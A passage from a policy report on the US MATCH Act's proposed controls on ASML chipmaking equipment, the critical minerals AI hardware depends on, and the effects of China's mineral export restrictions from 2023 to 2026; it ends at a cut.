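In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach "unacceptable". On November 26 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that opposing it was "a matter of national interest". Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) quotes him as saying the restrictions went "too far", partly because they covered technologies that cannot make AI chips. The Dutch prefer to judge licence applications case by case.

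Sjoerdsma's objection doesn't apply to immersion machines as a group, because SMIC uses them to make Huawei's AI chips. It is stronger for machines in factories that make only older kinds of chips. But a Chinese company might move a machine, or redirect an engineer's help, from one of those factories to one that makes AI chips.

He also accused Washington of a double standard for demanding tighter controls from allies while letting Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes him as saying, "That doesn't add up." The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, would partly address this complaint by blocking sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. But BIS could still license the older H200, which is far better than any chip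 the Netherlands could be accused of helping SMIC make today.

If the MATCH Act becomes law, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures. Sjoerdsma has sought help from Germany, France and the European Commission. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. An EU law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the bloc restrict trade, investment and access to public contracts when another country tries to force a policy on a member state.

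Such measures would draw on the size of the European market, which matters far more to the US than the Dutch market. They would require broad agreement among EU governments, many of which depend on the United States for defence. The Dutch campaign has otherwise relied on persuasion. Xinhua's *Dutch trade minister plans U.S. visit to oppose MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise and unnecessary" and promised a letter to Congress. Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for December 9 and 10, by which time the final House text was already public.

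Nvidia's hearing affected the bill's progress much more than anything the Dutch did, though the softer rule on servicing could be a sign of Dutch influence. The Dutch government probably doesn't have strong leverage over the United States, since it needed a last-minute trip to ask for changes.

### How much business would ASML lose?

China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026, as demand for AI chips raises its sales elsewhere. ASML can therefore bear the loss of Chinese customers better than it could a year ago, especially since it cannot make enough machines to meet demand. It could sell some of the immersion machines intended for China to other chipmakers, but it can't sell the servicing of machines in Chinese factories to anyone else.

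IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%. These figures seem too high for servicing alone. Servicing and upgrades bring in about 28% of ASML's revenue worldwide. If the share is the same in China, and China provides 20% of all revenue, servicing and upgrades there bring in only about 6% of the total. Dassen's estimate probably includes machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if ASML couldn't maintain them.

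China could also penalise ASML under its blocking rules for complying with foreign restrictions. Its Commerce Ministry warned in April that it would take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act passed. These could include further limits on the minerals that Western chipmakers need.

### Would the bill speed up Chinese rivals?

ASML argues that cutting off its Chinese customers would help its future competitors. Dassen made the case in October, and the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated it in November. The company wants to keep the business, but the argument is plausible. A Chinese factory that can buy a reliable ASML machine has little reason to struggle with an unproven domestic one. If it has to buy the domestic machine, that machine's maker gets income and, more importantly, a customer whose engineers can help find and fix faults.

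China was already working on its own immersion and EUV machines before the MATCH Act was introduced. American restrictions since 2019 helped motivate this work, but leaving exports of the older machines uncontrolled would not end it.

The bill's supporters want to slow Chinese chipmaking while China still depends on foreign machines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, argues that the US should send China neither AI chips nor the equipment to make them. Blocking only the chips would leave China free to import better tools and expand production. The MATCH Act would also put Dutch and Japanese toolmakers under rules closer to those their American competitors have faced since 2022. Many of the former US officials in Dylan's study now think Washington should have acted sooner and more forcefully.

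Chinese companies have prepared for a ban on new machines. According to IO+, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on servicing would hurt them sooner, because without ASML's maintenance their yields would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months.

The strict limit on servicing that the bill's supporters want might hold China back for anywhere from almost no time to about two and a half years, roughly estimated. If Trump signs the bill in December and the 150 days start then, they end in May 2027. A strict limit from that date would begin to reduce yields between May and November 2028. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang as expecting domestic lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030.

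Both ends of that range are uncertain. Chinese factories could take spare parts from stockpiled machines and hire former ASML engineers, so yields might fall more slowly. Chinese toolmakers also have to match ASML's alignment and reliability, which may take longer than Xiang expects. Even a one-year delay could matter for AI, because American developers would add far more compute in that year than China could make.

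The servicing limits are the most useful part of the bill for its supporters, but their effect would depend on how often BIS granted permission. If it approved most requests, the US would annoy its allies and give Chinese factories another reason to buy local machines, without slowing those factories much.

### Designing out American parts

Foreign companies can respond to American controls by removing the American content from their products. After the United States put commercial satellites under its strict arms export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space developed satellites that it advertised as free of the controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of them for a Chinese customer in 2007. Congress loosened the rules a few years later, partly because American satellite makers had lost sales.

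Without its US sites, ASML would find it much harder to build EUV machines than immersion machines, for which a Japanese company, Gigaphoton, already makes suitable lasers. For EUV, ASML would need a new light source, or would have to move Cymer's production out of San Diego while keeping the people who know how to do it. It would also have to replace the work done in Connecticut and Silicon Valley, and the US government could try to stop it from taking the technology abroad.

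Removing the American parts could free a machine from the 0% de minimis rule, but the foreign direct product rule would still apply as long as the machine contained chips from factories that use American tools. To escape that rule too, ASML would need chips made without equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, and no advanced factory outside China is trying to make chips that way.

The risk is therefore small for EUV over the next several years, but larger for simpler equipment. A Japanese or European maker of cleaning tools or wafer handlers may be able to choose a non-American pump or sensor at little extra cost. It might do so even if the current rules would still cover its product, in case Washington later returned to a test based on parts. American suppliers could lose many small orders this way before officials noticed any loss of leverage.

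Chinese chipmakers have a stronger reason than any US ally to stop using American technology, and they would stop using Dutch and Japanese equipment too. If they succeeded, neither the US nor the Netherlands could restrict China's chip industry, and ASML would face a Chinese competitor outside China.

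## Which critical minerals does AI hardware need, and who supplies them?

AI hardware contains small amounts of many metals, and China refines most of them. Gallium and germanium are the data-centre metals most exposed to supply disruption, because both are by-products with few refiners outside China. Rare earths matter to AI hardware mostly because chipmaking machines use them. The United States exports molybdenum and is the leading producer of very pure quartz, and Japan supplies most photoresist.

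Most of the figures below come from two annual surveys, the US Geological Survey (USGS) *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* and the International Energy Agency (IEA) *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*. A dash means the USGS gives no figure.

| Material | Use in AI hardware | China's share of mining | China's share of refining | US net import reliance, 2025 | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
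| Gallium | Power chips, lasers | By-product of aluminium | 99% | 100% | Silicon or silicon carbide in some power chips; indium phosphide in some lasers |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, networking chips | By-product, mainly of zinc | Largest producer; no reliable share | Over 50% | Fibre with a pure silica core, at higher cost |
| Tungsten | Contacts inside chips | 79% | – | Over 50% | Molybdenum in some chips |
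| Molybdenum | Chip wiring, EUV mirrors, tool parts | 37% | – | Net exporter | Tungsten |
| Rare earths | Magnets, wafer polishing | About 60% | Over 90% | Over two-thirds; 100% for heavy rare earths | Motors with weaker magnets or none |
| Tantalum | Capacitors, linings of chip wires | 3% | 47% of US metal and powder imports, 2021–24 | 100% | Ceramic, aluminium or niobium capacitors |
| Copper | Power cables, chip wiring, cooling | About 8% (2024) | About 50% of smelting capacity | 45% (2024) | Aluminium in power cables |
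| Natural graphite | Backup batteries | About 79% (2024) | Over 90% | 100% | Synthetic graphite; lead-acid batteries |

Net import reliance is the share of a country's consumption met by imports, after adjusting for exports and stock changes. The US figure covers only what American factories use, so it excludes the metals inside a server imported from Taiwan. It can also exclude simpler products, such as gallium arsenide wafers. American companies used about 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025 (Schnebele 2026, *Gallium*). The country also imported 110 tonnes of these wafers, which are 48% gallium by weight. They therefore contained about 53 tonnes of gallium, nearly three times the official consumption figure.

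### What the minerals do

Electricity reaches a data centre at thousands of volts, but a processor runs on about one volt. Gallium nitride chips handle some of the conversions in between. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *Critical Minerals* (2026) that gallium nitride has a wide bandgap, meaning its electrons need a lot of energy before they can carry current. This helps a chip withstand high voltages and waste less electricity as heat. Silicon carbide has a similar bandgap and can handle even higher voltages, but it switches less efficiently. GAO expects newer materials, such as boron nitride and diamond, to take more than ten years to develop.

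A data centre that lost its supply of gallium nitride could probably use older silicon power supplies and accept a higher electricity bill. The lasers that send data through optical fibres would be harder to replace. Many of those for short links use gallium arsenide, and those for longer links use indium phosphide. The United States imports all its indium and arsenic too.

Processors contain tungsten and tantalum. Tungsten fills the vertical contacts that join transistors to the copper wires above them. A thin layer containing tantalum lines many of those wires to keep copper atoms from spreading and ruining the transistors. Some capacitors on circuit boards also contain tantalum. These capacitors store charge and steady the voltage when a processor suddenly draws more power.

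Some chipmakers have begun to replace tungsten with molybdenum, which conducts better in very narrow wires. The switch would also move them to a metal that the United States has in abundance. China mined 67,000 of the world's 85,000 tonnes of tungsten in 2025 (Saloum 2026, *Tungsten*), and no American mine has produced it commercially since 2015. American mines produce 40,000 tonnes of molybdenum a year, 15% of the world total (Polyak 2026, *Molybdenum*). Chipmakers would still need a supplier to refine the ore into a very pure chemical.

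Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Neodymium and praseodymium make the strongest permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets working when they get hot. These magnets drive the moving stages in lithography machines, the arms of hard disks, and many cooling fans and pumps. Chipmakers also use another rare earth, cerium, in an oxide slurry that polishes wafers flat between layers. Cerium is the most plentiful rare earth, and a mine in California produces it, so its supply is less of a concern than that of dysprosium or terbium.

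Copper is the only metal in the table that data centres use in bulk. A commonly quoted figure is 27 tonnes per megawatt, from a Microsoft site in Chicago that opened in 2009. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would need 27,000 tonnes, or about 0.1% of the world's annual mine production. This estimate is rough because modern designs differ. The United States ranks sixth in the world in both mining and refining copper.

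### Minerals that matter more for cars, robots and weapons

Lists of "AI minerals" often include materials that data centres hardly need. GAO's study covers 11 minerals, but only four are included for their use in semiconductors (gallium, germanium, arsenic and indium). The other seven are included for their use in batteries (aluminium, cobalt, copper, graphite, lithium, manganese and nickel). Most lithium, cobalt and graphite for batteries goes into electric cars. A data centre needs batteries mainly to supply power for the minutes before its generators start, and lead-acid batteries can do that. An expert GAO interviewed said that more than 80% of the raw material for new lead-acid batteries comes from recycled ones.

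It helps to sort the minerals by where a shortage would first be felt:

| Where the shortage would start | Materials |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | Gallium, germanium, indium, tantalum, tungsten, copper |
| Chip factories and their tools | Magnet rare earths, cerium, molybdenum, yttrium |
| Mainly cars and robots | Lithium, cobalt, nickel, graphite, most rare-earth magnets |
| Mainly weapons and aircraft | Antimony, titanium, samarium |

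Some materials belong in more than one row. Yttrium protects jet engines from heat and also coats the inside of etching machines, where plasma would wear away most other materials. Germanium metal goes into the lenses of military night-vision equipment. Tungsten goes into armour-piercing shells, but about 60% of American tungsten goes into hard parts for drilling, cutting and similar work.

These differences affect how quickly a shortage would reach AI. A car factory without magnets may have to stop within weeks, but a running data centre already has its magnets, and a chip factory can keep using its existing lithography machines. A shortage would probably first delay deliveries of new machines and cooling equipment, and disrupt chip production later.

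The largest estimates of economic damage are therefore a poor guide to the risk for AI. The IEA calculates that the rare-earth controls China announced in October 2025, if fully applied, could endanger $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China, but that total includes cars, defence and energy as well as high-tech goods. Rhodium Group likewise sees China's dominance in magnets and batteries mainly as a threat to robots, self-driving vehicles and other devices that use AI in the physical world. Dependence on these Chinese supplies will become more serious if robots become a large part of the AI industry.

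### Why refining matters more than ore

Many of these minerals are fairly common in the ground. Saloum notes that every continent except Antarctica has significant tungsten resources. But a mine usually produces a concentrate, a powder with a much higher share of the metal than the original rock, which a refinery then has to turn into metal pure enough for electronics. A country with a mine but no refinery has to send its concentrate abroad for refining.

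China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks closely, with an average share of about 70% (Electric Energy Online, 2026). Indonesia leads in refining the other, nickel. China also accounts for about 60% of rare earth mining and over 90% of rare earth refining, according to Mining Digital's *IEA*, a trade-press summary of the agency's 2026 study.

A country can be a major supplier of tantalum without mining much of it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined about half of the world's tantalum in 2025, and China mined only 3%. Yet China supplied 47% of American imports of tantalum metal and powder from 2021 to 2024, according to *Tantalum* (Friedline, 2026).

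Trade statistics tend to obscure this dependence because they record the last country that shipped a material. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, the impure metal that other refiners purify, but only 18% of American gallium metal imports came directly from China between 2021 and 2024. Canada and Japan each supplied more. Similarly, USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that rare-earth products from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia began as raw materials from Australia, China and elsewhere. USGS (2026) lists China as an important supplier of 14 of the 33 critical minerals with the highest American import reliance, which probably understates China's role.

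New refineries struggle to compete with Chinese ones. The IEA finds that a refining project outside the dominant country costs 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. The equipment for refining gallium to the highest purity is also hard to get, because only one or two companies outside China make it.

#### By-product metals

No company mines ore just for its gallium. Bauxite, an aluminium ore, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. A refinery dissolves the bauxite to extract alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and can recover gallium from the same liquid if it has the right equipment. At the 2025 average import price of $580 a kilogram, all the gallium in a tonne of bauxite would be worth only $29, and no refinery recovers all of it.

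A higher gallium price can lead a refinery to install recovery equipment, but this takes time. Once the equipment is running, gallium output depends on how much bauxite the refinery processes, which depends on demand for aluminium. If aluminium demand falls, the supply of gallium can fall even while its price is rising.

The world has plenty of gallium. Its bauxite holds more than a million tonnes, compared with annual production of about 900 tonnes, but countries other than China lack the plants to recover it. China could produce 700 tonnes a year more than it does now, and that extra output would be nearly 37 times what American companies use. An investor in a rival plant therefore has to worry that Chinese producers will use their spare capacity and bring the price down.

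Copper, zinc and lead smelters supply many other by-products, but smelters outside China are struggling. Smelters normally earn part of their income from fees mines pay them to process concentrate. China built smelters faster than mines could supply them, so smelters now compete for concentrate. The benchmark copper fee fell to zero in 2026, and the fees for zinc and lead are negative, which means smelters give up part of the metal's value to get concentrate. China's share of copper smelting capacity rose from about 15% in 2005 to 50% in 2025. Smelters elsewhere used less than 70% of their capacity in 2025, compared with around 85% in China. When a smelter closes, its country loses the by-products along with the main metal.

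### Germanium, from zinc ore to a server rack

The Red Dog zinc mine in Alaska produces a zinc concentrate that contains traces of germanium. The United States has no plant that refines primary germanium from concentrate, so some of Red Dog's concentrate goes to a refinery in British Columbia. A mine in Tennessee also produced zinc containing germanium, but it has been idle since November 2023 (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*).

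At the smelter, acid dissolves the zinc, and most of the germanium ends up in a residue. Many smelters do not recover it from the residue. In earlier surveys, the USGS estimated that refiners might recover as little as 3% of the germanium in the world's zinc concentrates. To recover the germanium, a plant treats the residue with hydrochloric acid to make germanium tetrachloride, a liquid that boils at about 85 degrees Celsius. The plant then distills this liquid to remove the remaining impurities.

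Optical fibre makers can use germanium tetrachloride directly. They react it with oxygen and a similar silicon compound to make very pure glass. They build up the glass into a thick rod, then heat it and pull it into a thin fibre. Germanium in the fibre's core makes light travel slightly more slowly there than in the surrounding glass. Light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core, so it can travel many kilometres without escaping.

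Each fibre contains very little germanium. In a standard long-distance fibre, the core is about 9 micrometres across, so a kilometre of core has a volume of 0.064 cubic centimetres and weighs about 0.14 grams. If germanium dioxide makes up 6% of that weight, each kilometre of fibre contains about 6 milligrams of germanium.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects its 72 processors to one another with copper cables, but it needs fibre to reach other racks. A rough estimate of that fibre goes as follows:

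1. Each processor has a 400-gigabit network link, which commonly uses eight fibres. That makes 576 fibres per rack.
2. A very large cluster may have three levels of switches, with about as many links at each level. That brings the total to around 1,700 fibres.
3. If they average 50 metres in length, the rack needs about 86 kilometres of fibre.
4. At 6 milligrams per kilometre, the fibre contains about half a gram of germanium.

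Some short links use fibre with a much wider core, which holds roughly 50 times as much germanium per kilometre. If every link used it, the rack would need about 25 grams, worth around $100 at the average 2025 price. A one-gigawatt data centre with 5,000 such racks would then need about 125 kilograms, or 0.5% of US germanium imports in 2025. Fibre makers lose some germanium in production but recycle part of their waste.

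Cables between sites add to the total. A 1,000-kilometre cable with 864 fibres contains about 5 kilograms of germanium. AI data centres still use too little germanium to cause a shortage by themselves. But if the whole fibre industry lost its supply, they would have to compete with telephone and internet companies for what was left.

Fibre makers also depend less directly on China than infrared lens makers do. Lens makers use germanium metal, and China supplied 41% of American imports of the metal from 2021 to 2024. Fibre makers use germanium dioxide and germanium tetrachloride. Belgium and Canada together supplied 94% of dioxide imports, though some of Belgium's germanium comes from China.

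The IEA lists germanium in high-performance fibre as hard to replace. Some undersea cables already use a partial alternative, fibre with a pure silica core and fluorine added to the surrounding glass. This fibre costs more, and factories would need time to switch.

### Small quantities

American industry spends very little on several of these materials:

| Material | US quantity in 2025 | Approximate value |
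|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal used | 19 tonnes | $11 million |
| Germanium metal and dioxide imported | 24 tonnes | $66 million |
| Heavy rare earths imported | 100 tonnes | At most $101 million |
| Tantalum used | 890 tonnes | $190 million |

The figure for heavy rare earths assumes that every kilogram was terbium oxide, the most expensive heavy rare earth in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026). The four materials together were worth less than $370 million, while the Nvidia B300s for a single one-gigawatt data centre sell for about $14 billion.

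A tungsten film 50 nanometres thick across a whole wafer weighs about 0.07 grams, and the metal in it costs a third of a cent. A shortage can still stop production, because a chip doesn't work without its tungsten contacts. A factory that can't get the right tungsten gas can't finish a wafer that costs $17,500 to make, and it can't quickly switch suppliers because it has to test whether tiny differences in the gas's purity affect the chips.

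The low cost also means buyers hardly react to higher prices. The IEA estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. If supply falls, prices may have to rise several times over before enough buyers cut back. By early 2026, after Chinese export controls, gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. AI companies can outbid makers of cheap LED lamps in a shortage, but their money helps less if a government blocks sales to them altogether.

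Stockpiling is cheap for the same reason. A year's supply of gallium for all American users would cost about $11 million at the 2025 import price. Users held only 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries outside the dominant supplier would have a net cost of under $900 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of $1 trillion, the annual level that worldwide AI capital spending was approaching in 2026.

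Governments have not always seen the need to stockpile critical minerals. The US defence stockpile plan for fiscal year 2025 allowed sales of up to 5 tonnes of germanium, even though China had already restricted exports. Stockpiles also have to hold minerals in a form that manufacturers can use. An optical fibre factory can't use a germanium bar until it is converted into germanium tetrachloride, and a magnet maker needs metal rather than ore.

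### Japanese photoresists and American quartz

US allies supply some of the materials that are hardest to replace. Five Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical) make most of the world's photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, and nearly all of the resist for EUV machines. In the most common type of photoresist, light releases an acid that changes how easily the coating dissolves. An EUV resist must respond to very little light and still leave lines with smooth edges. Chipmakers adjust their whole process to a particular resist, so changing suppliers can take many months.

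In January 2019, TSMC discovered that a supplier had delivered a slightly contaminated batch of photoresist. It had to scrap so many wafers that it lost about $550 million of revenue in one quarter.

Japan showed that an ally can use this position too. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over compensation for wartime labour, it began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of EUV resist and two other materials to Korean companies. Chip production did not stop, because Samsung found some resist in Belgium and Japan approved the first shipments within about a month. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A long cut-off would be harder to withstand, because most photoresist expires within a year and buyers can't stockpile much of it.

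The United States has a comparable position in high-purity quartz. To grow silicon crystals for wafers, manufacturers melt silicon at over 1,400 degrees Celsius in a quartz crucible. Impurities in the crucible can get into the silicon. The heat also wears crucibles out, so manufacturers need a steady supply.

Two companies mine the world's purest natural quartz around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, calls the United States the leading producer and finds no economic substitute for most uses. Konvoy, an investor newsletter, estimates that the two companies hold 70 to 90% of the world market, but the USGS publishes no world total to check this against. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded the town and stopped both mines. They restarted within weeks, and existing stocks prevented a wafer shortage.

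China announced in April 2025 that it had found more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity quartz in Henan and Xinjiang. In early tests, the quartz reached a purity of 99.995 to 99.998%, compared with more than 99.999% at Spruce Pine. It has at least two to five times as many impurities as Spruce Pine quartz, so it may be suitable for solar cells sooner than for chips. The United States does not fully control the Spruce Pine quartz either, because both mining companies have foreign owners and at least one sends its quartz overseas for further processing.

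## What happened when China restricted these minerals?

Chinese exports of several minerals fell by more than half, and prices in Europe rose to four or five times their earlier level. American chipmakers still got most of what they needed, often through other countries. Car factories and makers of jet-engine coatings suffered more. For AI, the most serious problem has been slow licensing of indium phosphide, a material used in data-centre lasers. Reports of the shortage do not name an AI chip or data centre that it delayed, however. China has used the controls to win some concessions from the US. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of the harshest controls into January 2027.

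### Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023

In July 2023 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that companies would need a licence to export gallium and germanium starting August 1. The United States had restricted chip sales to China the previous October, and the Netherlands and Japan had joined its controls on chipmaking machines in March. The ministry named no target and said the licences would protect national security.

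*China's mineral export restrictions*, a study for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (Wachtmeister, 2025), reports that exports of both metals stopped in August and resumed in October, but that none went to the United States or the Netherlands. These customs records suggest that China was targeting the two countries. Most of its raw gallium exports had previously gone to the Netherlands. Beijing may have wanted to punish the Dutch for restricting ASML, or to stop traders there from reselling the metal to Americans.

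China added graphite to the licensing system in December 2023 and antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, in September 2024. Wachtmeister compared average monthly exports before and after each control, up to October 2025. The averages leave out the first three to six months of each control, when trade was most disrupted. The price column compares prices before the controls with their later peak. A dash means the study gives no European price.

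| Material | Controls began | Change in Chinese exports | Peak price rise in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, raw | August 2023 | −66% | 365% |
| Gallium, processed | August 2023 | −4% | – |
| Germanium | August 2023 | −60% | 400% |
| Natural graphite, flake | December 2023 | +2% | 15% |
| Antimony metal | September 2024 | −94% | 437% |
| Dysprosium oxide | April 2025 | −29% | 289% |
| Yttrium oxide | April 2025 | −50% | – |
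| Rare-earth magnets | April 2025 | +25% | – |

Graphite prices rose only a little because the market is larger, other countries also supply it, and demand from electric-car makers was weak. Buyers of gallium and germanium had few alternatives. The gallium price in China rose much less than in Europe and later fell. Germanium became more expensive in both places during 2024, so the controls may not explain all of its price increase in Europe.

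Chinese gallium exporters did not profit from the high prices abroad. The average value they declared for raw gallium fell by 19%, while the quantity fell by 66%, so their export income probably dropped by about 70%. That is a tiny loss for China as a whole. Traders who already held metal outside the country were better placed to gain.

### The ban on sales to the United States, December 2024

Washington tightened its chip controls despite the licences, in October 2023 and again on December 2, 2024. The next day MOFCOM issued Announcement 46, which has two main clauses. One bars exports of any dual-use item (a product with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. The other bars, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer and requires stricter checks on graphite sales, as *China continues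 suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026) explains.

Direct shipments of gallium and germanium had already stopped, so the ban mainly added a prohibition on passing the materials to Americans through third countries. Prices hardly moved at first. Fastmarkets' *China’s tighter gallium, germanium export controls* listed gallium in Rotterdam at $470 to $550 a kilogram on December 6, the same as a month earlier, though buyers struggled to find sellers.

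#### Relabelled gallium and antimony from Thailand

Companies widely evaded China's ban on sales to the United States through third countries. BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation, found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as, or more than, in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has only one smelter. A Thai subsidiary of a Chinese antimony producer shipped about 27 times as much to the United States as it had a year earlier.

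Levi Parker, the head of an American metals company, told Reuters how he gets about 200 kilograms of gallium a month from China. Buying agents collect it from producers, and a shipping company sends it through another Asian country with labels such as iron, zinc or art supplies. That would be 2.4 tonnes a year, about an eighth of what American companies use. Parker wanted 500 kilograms a month but feared that larger shipments would attract attention.

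American law allows these purchases, but Chinese law bans the sales, and sellers can go to prison for more than five years in serious cases. China began a campaign against mineral smuggling in May 2025. Its exporters have to investigate who will end up using the material, but a metal is hard to trace once someone has melted it down or relabeled it.

US imports of gallium metal more than doubled during the ban, from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 tonnes in 2025, according to Schnebele, but imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by more than a quarter. Together, imports of the metal and the gallium in the wafers fell only 7%, from about 84 tonnes to 78 tonnes. American manufacturers used slightly more gallium metal in 2025 than in 2024. They paid about 30% more per kilogram, which added roughly $3.5 million to the year's import bill.

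#### The predicted economic loss

The US Geological Survey's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) had estimated the damage from a more complete cut-off, in which China stopped all its net exports of both metals to every country for a year.

The model first calculates how far prices would rise. China's net gallium exports were 159 tonnes in 2022, and stocks and spare plants elsewhere could replace only part of them, so the rest of the world would have 39.5% less gallium. The USGS estimates an elasticity of demand of −0.53, so a 1% price rise cuts purchases by about half a per cent. For demand to fall to the remaining 60.5% of supply, the price would have to rise to about 2.6 times its old level (0.605^(−1/0.53)).

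The model then uses a table of what 405 American industries buy from one another to calculate how production could stay as close to normal as possible with the gallium available. A shortage directly affects only the part of an industry's output that contains the metal, but lost sales can spread to its suppliers and customers.

| Metal cut off | Price outside China | Supply outside China | Loss of US GDP (range) |
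|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | About 2.6 times as high | −39.5% | $3.1 billion ($1.7–8.2 billion) |
| Germanium | 1.26 times as high | −5.5% | $0.4 billion ($0.01–1.1 billion) |
| Both | – | – | $3.4 billion ($1.7–9.0 billion) |

The gallium loss is nearly 300 times what American companies spend on the metal in a year, but only 0.013% of US GDP. Higher prices account for 6% of the loss. The rest comes from products that companies could not make, and nearly half falls on the semiconductor industry. Losing germanium does less damage because stocks alone could replace up to 58% of China's net exports.

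Prices rose much more than the model predicted, especially for germanium, but American manufacturers did not have to cut their use of gallium. Almost all of the $3.1 billion loss in the model comes from missing material, so the real loss in 2025 was probably far lower. The estimate could still be useful for judging a stricter blockade, because China never stopped exports to every country at once. The model uses economic data from 2021, before the AI boom, so it could understate what a complete cut-off would cost now.

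### Indium phosphide

On February 4, 2025, the day a new 10% American tariff took effect, China began requiring export licences for tungsten, indium, bismuth, tellurium and molybdenum products. The list included indium phosphide, and China produces about 70% of the world's indium.

The American company AXT is the world's second-largest supplier of indium phosphide wafers and makes most of them in China. It received no export permits until June 2025, and Semiconductor Today reported that autumn that each permit took about three months. AXT's indium phosphide sales rose from $3.6 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $13.1 million in the third. Semiconductor Today later reported that they fell to $8 million in the fourth quarter and recovered to $13.6 million in early 2026. Only 1% of AXT's total revenue came from North America in early 2026, down from 6% a year earlier.

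Indium phosphide was still in short supply in June 2026. Reuters' *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (2026) reported that the price of a six-inch wafer had risen by 250% to $5,000. The chief executive of Coherent, an American maker of optical parts, had joined Trump's trip to China in May partly to complain about delayed licences. American and Chinese negotiators also discussed the material before the summit.

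An analyst at SemiAnalysis told Reuters that indium phosphide was one of several shortages holding back data centres. How much China contributed to the shortage is unclear. Another American optical company, Lumentum, had sold all its output through 2028 even after quadrupling production, so demand might have exceeded supply even without China's licensing rules. Japan's Sumitomo Electric, the other leading wafer maker, reported no effect on its production. But new plants take two to three years to open, which makes each delay in a Chinese permit matter more.

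### Licences for rare earths, April 2025

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths on April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced higher tariffs on nearly every country. The rules covered samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, as well as magnets containing them. By April 11, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%.

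Magnet exports fell by 73% in May. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week that month because it had run out of magnets, and Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift car in Japan. Exports had recovered by July and August. The 25% increase in the table leaves out the spring months when factories stopped, so it greatly understates the disruption.

The United States and China agreed in May to cut their tariffs for 90 days, but US officials thought China was issuing rare-earth licences too slowly. At the end of May, the United States blocked sales of chip design software to Chinese companies. On June 27 the two governments announced a deal to speed up the licences, and the United States lifted the software ban on July 3.

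Magnet shipments recovered faster than shipments of some raw materials. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that China sent the United States 17 tonnes of yttrium in the eight months after the controls began, down from 333 tonnes in the eight months before. In February 2026 it sent 20 tonnes, still less than a third of the amount in January 2025. That month, MEXC, citing customs data and industry executives, put the price at about 69 times its level a year earlier. Two North American companies that coat engine parts had temporarily stopped production.

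Taipei Times (2026) reported in February that American semiconductor companies were running low on scandium and had asked Washington for help with delayed licences. The chips most at risk were radio components for 5G phones and base stations, rather than AI processors.

### The 0.1% rule, October 2025

On October 9, 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) extended its controls to goods made outside China. Under its Announcement 61, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to ship certain products from one foreign country to another. The announcement resembles the American rules that ASML faces.

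MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025) requires a licence for a listed foreign product if specified Chinese rare-earth metals, alloys and oxides make up 0.1% or more of its value. The list covers magnets containing samarium, dysprosium or terbium, parts and assemblies that include those magnets, and sputtering targets (blocks of material that chipmakers use to deposit thin films). Neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, does not count towards the 0.1%.

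The controls also cover two other kinds of product, with no minimum share. The first is listed products of Chinese origin, such as a magnet that a German company bought from China and wants to resell in America. The second is products made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if the ore came from Australia. Georgetown University's English translation of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) adds a condition to this second category, that the rare earths must also be Chinese, which is not in the Chinese original.

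#### A server rack under the rule

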